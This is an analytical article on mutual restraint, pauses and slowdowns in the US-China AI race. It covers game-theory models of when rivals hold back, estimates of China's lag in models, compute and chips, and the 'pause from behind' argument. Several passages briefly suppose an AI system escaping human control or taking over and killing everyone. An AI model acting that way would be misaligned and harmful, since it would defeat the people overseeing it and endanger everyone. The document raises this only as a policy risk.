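# Mutual restraint and slowdown proposals in technology races between rival states

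## What would rival states be restraining, and who is behind in AI?

In a technology race between states, rival governments, or the companies and laboratories inside their borders, compete to develop a powerful technology sooner or to a higher level than the other side. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop the hydrogen bomb, ballistic missiles and space flight, and the United States and China are now racing to develop artificial intelligence (AI). Mutual restraint is any arrangement, written or tacit, in which both rivals hold back from something they could do.

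Formal models of races usually distinguish a Leader, the state that is ahead, from a Laggard, a neutral term for the state that is behind. These labels reflect what governments believe as much as the facts, because neither government can see all of the other's work. Either state can propose restraint, but nearly every form of restraint also affects the gap between them. Both governments will therefore see an offer that would help the Laggard catch up very differently from one that would keep it in second place.

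### Inventing a technology and stockpiling a weapon

An arms race in the narrower sense is a competition to accumulate weapons that both sides already know how to make. By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had working hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles, and much of their contest was over how many each side had. Satellites can count missile silos, and a treaty can set a limit. In a race to develop a technology, the technology is still unfinished, and neither side knows how hard the next step will be or what the result will do. A Laggard can also read published papers, hire the Leader's engineers or steal its files, so a lead in know-how tends to shrink unless the Leader keeps adding to it.

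AI involves both invention and accumulation. The methods for building a better model are knowledge, but training and running one also takes compute, which is processing capacity supplied mostly by specialised chips. Chips are physical objects that a state can buy, make, count and stockpile.

Races also differ in whether they end. Some have a finish line, where the first to arrive gains an advantage that the other side cannot undo. In others, such as trade or naval power, relative position matters indefinitely. People in Washington hold both views of AI, sometimes within one institution. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, presents American controls on chip exports as part of a contest over advanced AI systems. Its title treats artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work,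 as the prize. Featherston (2026), in *Tech Edge*, also from CSIS, argues that winning "is not about any single breakthrough" and that leadership requires competing across the full range of technologies. The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) likewise calls the AI race a marathon, not a sprint.

A three-month lead could decide a race that has a finish line, but in a race without one, the capacity to keep going for decades matters more. A Leader who thinks the finish line is close has little reason to stop short of it unless crossing it is dangerous. The most likely finish line in AI is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. This is also the point at which many technologists fear loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Recursive self-improvement might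 therefore give one state a decisive advantage, but it might also harm both.

### What restraint does to the gap

Governments and researchers have proposed many kinds of limits, and the terms for them are often used loosely. The table shows the main forms and how each affects the gap between Leader and Laggard if both comply.

| Form | What both states accept | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Each stays at its present level | Preserves it |
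| Cap | A common ceiling above where either now stands | Closes it: the Leader reaches the ceiling first and waits there |
| Pause | A temporary stop to a defined activity, such as training more capable models | Preserves it during the stop; afterwards it may widen or close, depending on how each side used the time |
| Slowdown (pacing) | Continued development at a deliberately reduced speed | Preserves it if both move at the same speed; closes it if the limit slows only the Leader |
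| Ban | Neither side builds or keeps the technology | Closes it, but leaves a gap in the ability to rebuild |
| Rule on use | Both forgo certain uses while development continues | Leaves it free to widen or close, but reduces what a lead is worth in the forbidden use |

Whether a slowdown preserves the gap between two states depends on whether the gap is measured in capability or time. Suppose both states improve their models at the same speed, *v*, and the Laggard trails by a time *τ*. The gap in capability is *v* × *τ*. If both halve their speed, that gap stays the same, but the Laggard now needs 2*τ* to cover it, so a three-month lag becomes a six-month lag. If only the Leader halves its speed, the Laggard catches up after 2*τ*, or six months in this example. If only the Leader stops, the Laggard catches up in three months.

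What a limit covers matters as much as its form. A freeze on the number of chips would hold the ratio of chips constant, but the state with more chips could run more experiments and might keep pulling ahead in models. A freeze on models would leave both sides free to build data centres, and a Leader with more factories and money could end the freeze further ahead than it began. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, defines pacing as running frontier AI research and development below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that laboratories spend on it, while continuing to deploy AI. Pacing in this sense would restrain research but leave states free to compete economically. In July 2026, according to the Washington think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to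 build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, and they had a similar kind of pacing in mind.

Forms of restraint also differ in how firmly they bind governments. Communication passes on information without obliging anyone to hold back. An example is the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026, a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents. A proposal is an offer by one side and has no effect on the other until it responds. A political commitment is a public promise that creates no legal duty, though breaking it would damage a government's reputation. The usual example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. A binding agreement creates duties under international law, normally through a treaty. Even treaties usually allow withdrawal, and the United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after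 giving six months' notice. Legal force is a poor guide to how much an arrangement restrains states, since two states that tacitly stop testing a weapon have restrained themselves more than two that sign a treaty to consult each other about it.

### Why rivals race when both might prefer not to

The political scientist John Herz introduced the term "security dilemma" in 1950 to describe how two states can end up in a race even if neither wants to attack. One state arms itself to feel safer. The other, unsure of its purpose, feels less safe and arms in turn, which the first state takes as proof that it was right to worry. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most severe when attack has the advantage over defence and observers cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. In AI, the two are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair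 its own networks or break into a rival's, and the training looks the same from outside.

The tables below use game theory to describe this situation more exactly. States A and B each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to restrain themselves or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The basic argument depends only on the order of the numbers; their sizes are illustrative.

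In the prisoner's dilemma, each state likes best to race while the other holds back:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B holds back, state A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Assurances do not help, because even a state that fully trusts its rival to hold back does better by racing.

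The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while any one of them can run off and catch a hare alone. Here the best outcome for each state is mutual restraint:

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now wants to do whatever B does. The two stable outcomes are that both restrain or both race, and which one occurs depends on trust. If A thinks that B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* to A on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. A state can prefer mutual restraint and still race because it thinks its rival is too likely to race.

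In a stag hunt, a credible proposal, an inspection or a visible first step can be enough to secure mutual restraint, because each raises *p*. In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs must also change. For example, if a state caught racing while its rival holds back suffers a penalty worth more than 1 point, its payoff in the first table falls from 4 to below 3, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Repeated dealings between the same two states can have a similar effect.

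Which game the AI race resembles depends on what each government believes. If a government believes the race has a finish line and a prize for the winner, it resembles a prisoner's dilemma. If it believes uncontrolled AI would harm the winner too, the race resembles a stag hunt, because racing alone is then less attractive. The two governments may hold different beliefs and face different payoffs. A Leader confident of winning may prefer that both race rather than both hold back, which game theorists call deadlock. In that case, no offer of equal restraint will persuade it.

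### How far behind is China?

China is behind in AI models, compute and chips in late 2026, according to published estimates. The gap ranges from about two months to about four years, depending on the measure.

The smallest estimates of the gap come from comparing publicly available models. Most of these comparisons concern open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, because leading Chinese developers release their models in that form and leading American ones mostly do not. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found when a publicly available proprietary model first matched each major open-weight model's score on the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.2, from the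 American company Anthropic, led with 368. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China is ahead among open-weight models.

The 93-day figure depends on the day of measurement. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it then grew by a day each day. Customers had been able to use the model over the internet since 23 October, and counting from that date gives 52 days. The two countries looked almost level at that point. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 on a different Artificial Analysis index, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three below Claude Opus 5.5. A lag measured on release day will always look shorter than an average over the months between releases. This may partly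 explain why the research organisation Epoch AI found a longer lag. On its own capabilities index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months from January 2026.

The size of the gap also depends on the test. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. A likely explanation is that developers can tune a model to a public test, or that its questions end up in the training data, though the private tests may also measure harder skills. Once the best models score near the maximum on a test, a Laggard can match their scores without matching their ability. For this reason, the research firm SemiAnalysis splits its history of open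 models into eras and judges early models by the benchmarks that defined the state of the art at the time.

Broader judgements tend to fall towards the upper end of these ranges. Dan Wang, writing for the Hoover Institution in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead. The think tank Brookings says "several months or more". Some commentators expect the gap to grow. According to Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, Chinese companies had relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres outside China, and the outputs of American models, which they used to train their own (distillation). In November Washington and the American laboratories moved to block all three, and Parekh expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to nine. The headline of Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions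 are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) also gives nine months, as an upper limit. These are forecasts, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too early to test them.

#### Compute and chips

The gap in compute is far wider. Parrack puts the American advantage at about nine to one, and Wang at roughly seven to one. In its account of AI chip ownership worldwide, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading chips at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies, and that their share had been falling. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips, whose number is very uncertain. A report on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page estimates that through 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022. The median estimate, 660,000 H100-equivalents,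 would be about a third of all China's compute, and including it would raise the Chinese share from 5 per cent to perhaps 7 or 8.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the computing capacity of a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye measured the cooling units on the roofs, worked out how much heat these could remove, and from that estimated the electrical power of the computers inside at 286 megawatts across four buildings, three of them already running. Using sales records that suggested which chips were installed, they estimated the campus's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest AI data centre in the world. The 90 per cent interval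 runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

China is weakest in chip manufacturing. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 6 million or so, and that Huawei's flagship has about a seventh of the throughput of Nvidia's B300. Multiplying these two gaps gives Nvidia a lead of roughly 25 to 1 in total computing power. Huawei's best chip delivers half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022, so Somala and Bye place Huawei about four years behind and expect a similar gap in 2030. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, cannot pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's partner, TSMC,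 because export controls keep the necessary lithography machines out of China, and Chinese replacements are unlikely before 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by wiring 8,192 weaker chips into one system, whereas Nvidia links 72 strong ones in a rack, but communication across so many chips is slower.

Estimates from the Institute for Progress (IFP), which the Hudson Institute cites, are lower still. They put Huawei's output in 2026 at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or 1 to 2 per cent of American production. The figures in Somala and Bye imply more than 200,000. The sources differ partly on how many usable chips Huawei can make, and partly because Somala and Bye compare Huawei with Nvidia, while IFP compares it with all American production. They also differ on how to convert between chips. Cottier and Bye count a B300 as 2.5 H100s, while the ratios in Somala and Bye imply about 3.5.

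#### Deployment

How much AI each country can use in its economy depends partly on its compute. Parrack reasons that if their models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China. A shortage of compute already affects Chinese firms. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computers. The United States also appears to lead in spending. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025.

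Chinese models can still spread without Chinese chips. Once Moonshot publishes a model's weights, any company can run it on its own machines, and Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American infrastructure gives those models a platform. China also has a vast build-out of electric power, which Yew and Wen (2026) describe in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. It could help China narrow the gap, though power is of limited use to a country short of chips.

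#### Why months and multiples do not match

A country with a ninth of the compute can be only a few months behind, partly because following is easier than leading. A Laggard knows which approaches worked and can train on the Leader's outputs. National totals also overstate the difference between individual laboratories. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart but does research only about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of the compute ratio, because research does not divide neatly into parallel tasks. The compute gap may matter more in future, as AI systems take over more of the research and chips begin to substitute for researchers. If China pooled its laboratories' chips and the United States did not, the comparison between laboratories would shift in China's favour.

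Public indexes cannot establish the true lag because they exclude unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. The true lag equals the public lag plus the time American laboratories hold a model back before release, minus the time Chinese laboratories do. With a public lag of three months, an American delay of four months and a Chinese delay of one, the true lag would be six months. A Leader who slows its releases but not its training will therefore seem to lose ground while keeping its lead. Some models are never released and so appear in no public comparison; Parrack counts a cancelled OpenAI release among the setbacks of 2026. Public comparisons can also overstate the lead. Parrack argues that if a rival can steal a model's weights, much or all of the lead could disappear overnight.

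American and Chinese officials both describe China as behind in AI, but in different terms. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told a hearing that the United States must "maintain a decisive lead in the AI race". The White House's AI Action Plan, as quoted by American Global Strategies, ties military and economic benefits to having the largest AI "ecosystem", which makes size a goal alongside having the best model. Chinese leaders speak more of catching up and of access. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed for China to become a leading world centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must recognise its gaps in AI and redouble its efforts. Three months later, Premier Li Qiang complained in Shanghai that a few countries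 and companies held most of the key resources.

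## Why might the state that is behind be well placed to propose restraint?

Four arguments favor the Laggard as the proposer, even though the Leader has more to offer and more to withhold. First, the Laggard expects to lose a race without limits, so it gives up less by stopping. Second, its offer takes away the Leader's main reason to hurry. Third, nobody can accuse it of trying to freeze its own lead. Fourth, the terms it can get may worsen if it waits.

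### The Laggard expects to lose

In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander, a supporter of a mutual pause argues with an opponent who keeps mistaking this for a proposal that America stop alone. The supporter says the Chinese are "losing the race, so their incentive to pause is stronger than ours". The supporter wants Washington to make the offer and is suggesting that Beijing might accept it. But if China would gain more from a pause, it also has the stronger reason to propose one.

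The state that is behind is well placed to propose restraint only if it has stopped believing that it can win. In laboratory contests for a single prize, about a quarter of the players who have fallen behind put in the least effort the rules allow, and most of these are far behind. Almost as many put in the maximum, and most of these are close to the leader. A government a few months behind could react either way.

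### Pausing from behind

A bolder version of the argument, known as "pause from behind", is that a Laggard should stop even without a promise from the Leader. In this scenario, two states are racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Whoever builds it first either controls the world or loses control of its AI, which then kills everyone. The longer the states pause before that point, the lower the risk of losing control. If the Laggard cannot win, racing only makes the Leader hurry. The Laggard might as well stop, let the Leader see that it has stopped, and hope the Leader then takes the time to build superintelligence safely.

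Stopping is the Laggard's best move under these conditions:

- At current speeds, it has no possibility of getting there first.
- The Leader will not become so cautious that the Laggard could overtake it.
- The Laggard would rather survive under a victorious Leader than see AI take over.
- Being first decides everything, so a second-rate superintelligence is not worth racing for.

The Leader should then pause in response if three things are true:

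- The Laggard has really stopped, and the Leader would know if it started again.
- The Laggard could not catch up after restarting, provided that the Leader restarted too.
- No new technical approach will emerge during the pause that could give the Laggard a chance.

If all of this holds, each state faces an easy choice. The Leader will win and the Laggard will lose either way, so each is choosing only between a higher and a lower risk of catastrophe. Neither has to think that the risk is high. The Leader does not have to trust the Laggard to stay stopped, because the Leader can always resume, and the length of its pause depends on how many months it will trade for a given cut in risk. The Laggard does not have to be confident that the Leader will respond. If it thinks the Leader will pause with probability *r*, and a pause would cut the risk by *x* percentage points, stopping cuts the risk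 by *r* × *x* points on average. For example, if there is a 40 per cent chance of a pause that would cut the risk by 20 points, stopping cuts it by 8 points on average.

The conditions are hard to meet, and some ways of meeting them are dangerous. A Leader can make the Laggard's position hopeless by racing harder, but this also raises the risk that the pause is supposed to reduce. It could more safely promise to treat other countries well after winning, so that the Laggard minds losing less. The Laggard could handicap itself, for example by giving up chips, to reassure the Leader that it cannot catch up. If several states are behind the Leader, all of them would have to stop.

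In May 2026 the writer who had proposed the argument disowned most of it because of two serious problems. First, AI might not advance smoothly enough near the end of the race for one state to stop, the other to notice, and both to adjust. If progress comes in jumps, a Leader cannot count on restarting in time. Second, a short pause would not be nearly enough to make superintelligence safe. If safety takes years of work, the pause has to last for years, and the Laggard's prospects could change in that time. The simpler incentive argument still holds, because a state that expects to lose has less to give up in a negotiated pause.

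China does not clearly meet the conditions in late 2026. Its best public models are months behind American ones, which means few people in Beijing would put its chance of winning at zero. Its leaders also talk about AI mostly in terms of economic growth and access, and a country with those aims would find second-best AI well worth having.

### A worked example

A numerical example shows how much depends on these conditions. Suppose each state values winning safely at 100, a safe win by its rival at 20, and a catastrophe at 0. The chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent if the Leader races and 10 per cent if it slows down. If there is no catastrophe, the Laggard has a 5 per cent chance of winning.

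A race without a catastrophe is worth 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 20 = 24 to the Laggard on average. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 70 per cent, so racing is worth 0.7 × 24 = 16.8. If the Laggard concedes and the Leader uses the time to slow down, the Laggard gets 0.9 × 20 = 18. A mutual pause that leaves the odds of winning unchanged gives it 0.9 × 24 = 21.6. The same method gives the Leader's payoffs.

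| What the two states do | Laggard's payoff | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 16.8 | 67.2 |
| Laggard concedes, Leader races on | 14 | 70 |
| Laggard concedes, Leader slows down | 18 | 90 |
| Both pause, with the odds unchanged | 21.6 | 86.4 |

Conceding gains the Laggard only 1.2 points, and small changes can eliminate this advantage. If its chance of winning is above about 7 per cent, it does better by racing. If it dreads the Leader's victory enough to value it at 5 instead of 20, it gets 6.8 by racing and 4.5 by conceding, even with a 5 per cent chance of winning.

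The Laggard must also be fairly sure that the Leader will slow down in response. If the Laggard concedes and the Leader races on, the Laggard ends up with 14 points, 2.8 fewer than if it had raced. If the Leader does slow down, the Laggard gains only 1.2, so conceding makes sense only if it thinks the Leader is at least 70 per cent likely to do so. If the Laggard had a 1 per cent chance of winning, 14 per cent confidence would be enough, and if it had no chance, any possibility of the Leader slowing down would be enough. Pause from behind therefore depends on the Laggard having almost no chance of winning.

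A mutual pause is much more robust. If it doesn't change the odds of winning, it raises both states' payoffs by the same proportion, 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 29 per cent, whatever those odds are and whatever value either state puts on a rival's victory. Even the Laggard that dreads losing gains, going from 6.8 to 8.8. It can also keep racing until the Leader accepts, so it loses little if the Leader refuses. A Laggard is therefore usually better off offering to stop if the Leader does than stopping alone.

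The difficulty is keeping each state's odds of winning unchanged. The Leader gets 67.2 by racing, so it will refuse a pause that raises the Laggard's chance of winning above about 32 per cent. That limit depends on how dangerous the Leader thinks the race is. If it puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent in a race and 2 per cent under a pause, it will refuse once the Laggard's chance exceeds about 9 per cent. Two governments that agree on who is ahead can therefore still fail to reach a deal because one of them fears the technology less.

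### Removing the Leader's reason to hurry

American officials often cite China when they reject a slowdown. On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at a public event, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes the remark in arguing for talks with Beijing. If Bessent's reason is the real one, a Chinese offer to pause would address it. Washington would then have to check whether the offer was genuine or find another reason to continue.

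The United States might well find a reason to refuse a Chinese offer of restraint. American laboratories race each other for customers and investors, and a Chinese pause would not change that. Some officials want the economic and military benefits of AI as soon as possible, whatever China does. People may also value an offer from an adversary less than the same offer from a neutral country, an effect that psychologists call reactive devaluation.

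This claim is also in tension with the incentive argument. The more hopeless the Laggard's position, the more it gains from stopping, but the less the Leader needs it to stop. In the worked example, the Laggard's concession is worth only 2.8 points to a Leader that keeps racing and 22.8 points to one that slows down, but a Leader whose rival had no chance could slow down without any concession. The Laggard's offer matters most when the Laggard is close enough to worry the Leader and far enough behind to doubt its own chances. A very close race is worse for restraint, because each side then has the most to gain from a sprint.

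China may be in roughly this position, though whether its leaders doubt their chances is harder to know.

### No lead to protect

When a state that is ahead proposes a freeze, it is asking its rival to accept second place. Chinese commentators took American technology executives' call for a slowdown in September 2026 this way. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, collected their reactions for Global Times, a state-run newspaper. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that when staying ahead gets harder, "you want everyone else to slow down", and predicted that no company would really do so itself. A newspaper's choice of experts is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think, but the suspicion had some basis. Qi pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation by Chinese laboratories,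 which would both hold China back while the Americans slowed down.

Some American advocates of a pacing deal accept that China will not agree to one that leaves it permanently in second place, as Salib and Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026). A Laggard that proposes restraint itself avoids this objection. If it offers a freeze, it is volunteering for second place, and the Leader can hardly call that a grab for advantage.

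The Leader will have the opposite suspicion, that the offer is a bid to catch up. This is plausible even if the offer is sincere, because a Leader that has stopped is easier to overtake, and the Laggard could later find good reasons to break the agreement. Suppose both states in the worked example have paused, and the Laggard now expects 21.6. If it secretly restarts and the risk of catastrophe returns to 30 per cent, it gains from cheating once its chance of winning rises above about 14 per cent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar case in a formal model and calls it "Subversion": the state in front fears a catastrophe and pauses, while the state behind sees a chance to overtake and races.

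A Laggard can also catch up without cheating, depending on what the pause leaves out. *Pause For Thought*, an earlier post on Alexander's blog, points out that a pause in training large models would not slow progress in hardware. When the pause ended, companies would rush to use the better chips, and AI would advance in one large jump. After two or three years, the United States would probably gain most from that jump because it has the stronger chip supply. Over ten or twenty years, China might build the factories and machines it now lacks. An American official could reasonably see a short pause in model training as safe and a long one as favoring China.

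A Laggard can reduce the suspicion that it wants to use a pause to catch up by choosing carefully which limit to propose. The Leader would have good reason to be wary of a high cap. A freeze on both models and chips is more believable, because a Laggard that planned to catch up would have little reason to propose it. If Salib and Goldstein are right about China, however, China is least likely to make the offer that would most reassure the United States.

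The worked example suggests there is still room between these positions. A Laggard that values its rival's victory at only 5 would reject a pause that removed all its chances of winning, but it would accept one that left it a chance of about 3 per cent or more. The Leader would accept a pause that left the Laggard a chance of up to about 32 per cent. Any deal between those limits is better for both than racing, but the two governments would still have to agree on a point in that range, and neither could measure the odds.

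Another objection is that the Laggard has little to give up. A state with a small share of the world's compute loses little by offering to stop training the most powerful models if it was not about to train them. The Leader would be giving up much more, at least in the short term. The Laggard's offer would therefore be more persuasive if it covered something the Laggard does well. In China's case, this could include limits on releasing powerful open-weight models, where its laboratories lead.

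### Waiting may make the terms worse

The Laggard can bargain because the Leader wants something from it, but the Leader wants it less as the gap widens. In the worked example, a Leader facing a rival with a 15 per cent chance of winning would accept a pause that raised this chance to at most about 39 per cent. If the rival's chance were 5 per cent, the limit would be 32 per cent. Eventually the Laggard falls so far behind that the Leader can slow down safely without an agreement and has no need to offer anything. Recursive self-improvement could bring this about quickly.

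A Leader might also abandon a deal once it no longer needed the other side. This is a commitment problem, because the Leader cannot easily make a believable promise not to use the power it will have later. A Laggard that expects to weaken therefore has reason to ask early for terms that are hard to reverse.

The argument reverses if the Laggard expects to catch up. A government that believes its chip industry will match its rival's within a decade should prefer to wait, and the Leader should then want an agreement now. Chinese officials may be more hopeful about catching up than the American and other outside analysts who expect China to stay behind, and they will decide when to make an offer based on their own forecast.

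An agreement to pause can also weaken over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which both sides stop improving their AI but keep adding compute. The gap in capability stays the same, but a Laggard that cheats can close it faster because it has more chips. In the paper's illustrative case, the time the Laggard needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months two years later, which leaves the Leader less time to notice and respond. A Laggard that wants a long pause may therefore have to accept limits on compute as well.

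#### Showing weakness

An early offer also has a drawback, because it may signal to the Leader that the Laggard thinks it is losing. Suppose the Leader had believed that its rival had a 30 per cent chance of winning and would have accepted a pause that raised this to at most 51 per cent. If the Leader concludes from the offer that the true figure is 5 per cent, it will accept at most 32 per cent. The Leader still prefers a pause that keeps the odds unchanged, so a deal is still possible, but the Laggard gets poorer terms. A less careful Leader might also conclude that one more push would win the race.

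How much an offer of restraint reveals depends on what the Leader already knows. Washington knows that China is behind but not how Chinese leaders judge their own prospects, and an offer to stop would be a clue. Chinese leaders could make this clue less informative by calling for restraint regularly, in good years as well as bad, or by making the offer through a group of countries. The drawback is that the Leader learns to ignore routine appeals.

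### The case for the Leader going first

Many people who want restraint think the Leader should begin. They mainly argue that only the Leader can slow the frontier, meaning the highest capability anyone has reached. If the Leader stops, the most advanced and possibly most dangerous models arrive later, which wouldn't happen if only the Laggard stopped. The Laggard may then slow down too, because it has less to copy.

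In Gan's model, the follower's progress each month is the sum of its own research and a fraction of the gap between it and the Leader, which stands for ideas that spread from the Leader. When the Leader halts, the gap shrinks and fewer ideas spread, so the follower takes longer to catch up than its lag suggests. In the main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to reach a Leader that has stopped. Gan took both figures from a scenario by another group, the AI Futures Project, and calculated that the follower must draw 81 per cent of its initial progress from the Leader to reproduce them. Nobody has measured the real share. The follower's own resources also matter a great deal, since one with as much compute as the Leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

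A Leader with a large enough lead could pause for a few months to show that it was serious and still be ahead. It would also have more room for error than the Laggard, and its example might calm a rival that was racing mainly out of fear. A Laggard that believes a victorious Leader could disarm it may even consider attacking the Leader's data centres first. Visible restraint by the Leader weakens that motive, which a promise from the Laggard cannot do.

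The objection is that a Leader who slows down alone gives up some of the lead it may need later. If the race is close when AI becomes most dangerous, neither side will have time to test its systems properly. By contrast, a state with thousands of nuclear warheads can scrap some as a gesture and still deter an attack. If the slowdown left the Laggard with less to copy, the Leader would lose less of its lead, but the gap would probably still narrow. Gan finds that timing also matters. When the follower was racing, some domestic safety rules lowered the Leader's own risk of causing a catastrophe but raised the risk for the world. These rules slowed the Leader late in development, when the follower could catch up at a dangerously high level of capability.

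Anthropic has drawn a more hawkish conclusion from America's position. In its account of how competition with China might look in 2028, it argues that democracies must lead in AI to shape the rules, and that their main task is to avoid wasting a large advantage in compute. A bigger lead would give America more time to be careful and more to bargain with, but it would also make China more suspicious of any freeze America then proposed.

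Salib and Goldstein would use the Leader's strength differently, by threatening to throttle trade if China refuses a mutual deal. Such a threat makes racing less attractive. In the worked example, the Laggard that dreads its rival's victory gets 6.8 by racing and 4.5 by accepting permanent second place, so a penalty on racing of more than 2.3 points would change its choice. The Laggard has no comparable threat over the race as a whole. But a state that signs under pressure has a strong reason to break the agreement when the pressure eases, and a deal that left it some chance of coming first would need a smaller threat.

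A state can propose restraint without being the first to stop. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes the researcher David Krueger, who proposes that company leaders agree to a conditional pause, followed by the United States and China, and then by other countries, so that America never stops alone. Krueger focuses on persuading Americans because he thinks China has already shown more interest in slowing down. The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing asked for less. According to Fortune (2026), they wanted American support for an international effort to develop the necessary "technical and governance tools". The Center for American Progress wants Washington to open talks on pacing and to propose, if Beijing is willing, a direct line for urgent AI safety concerns.

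Either state could make a conditional offer of this kind without falling behind if the other refused. An offer from China would be harder to dismiss as an attempt to protect a lead, though an American offer would cover the leading models.

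## What do game-theory models say about when a rival accepts?

A state will accept an offer of restraint, and keep to it, if it expects to do better that way than by racing. Game theorists have worked out when this holds under many different assumptions, but their results conflict on whether the Leader or the Laggard is harder to hold to a deal. Much of the conflict arises because the deals they model affect the gap between the two states in different ways.

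### Restraint that depends on the other side's restraint

If two states play a prisoner's dilemma once, both race. Repeated play lets each state make its own restraint depend on the other's. Under the simplest such rule, the grim trigger, a state holds back until the other races, then races in every round after that.

Whether this rule works depends on what a state gets in each round:

- *T*, the temptation, for racing while the other holds back
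- *R*, the reward, when both hold back
- *P*, the punishment, when both race
- *S*, the sucker's payoff, for holding back while the other races

In a prisoner's dilemma, *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. The model also uses a discount factor, *δ*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a state values the next round compared with this one.

A state that keeps the deal gets *R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *δ*). A state that breaks it gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, or *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping the deal is at least as good if

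*R*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* and rearranging gives

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

Suppose *T* is 5 and *R* is 3 for both states. The Laggard would do badly in an unlimited race, so its *P* is 0, while the Leader's is 2. The Laggard then needs a discount factor of at least 2/5 (0.4), and the Leader needs at least 2/3 (about 0.67). If both have a discount factor of 0.5, the Laggard will keep the deal and the Leader will break it, because a return to racing is a milder punishment for the state that expects to win. The Laggard could fix this by offering the Leader better terms, such as a deal worth 3.5 a round to it, which the Leader would keep at 0.5.

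The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be another round. If both states value next year at 95 per cent of this one, the Leader in this example will break the deal once it puts the chance of the race ending within a year above about 30 per cent, and the Laggard will break it above about 58 per cent.

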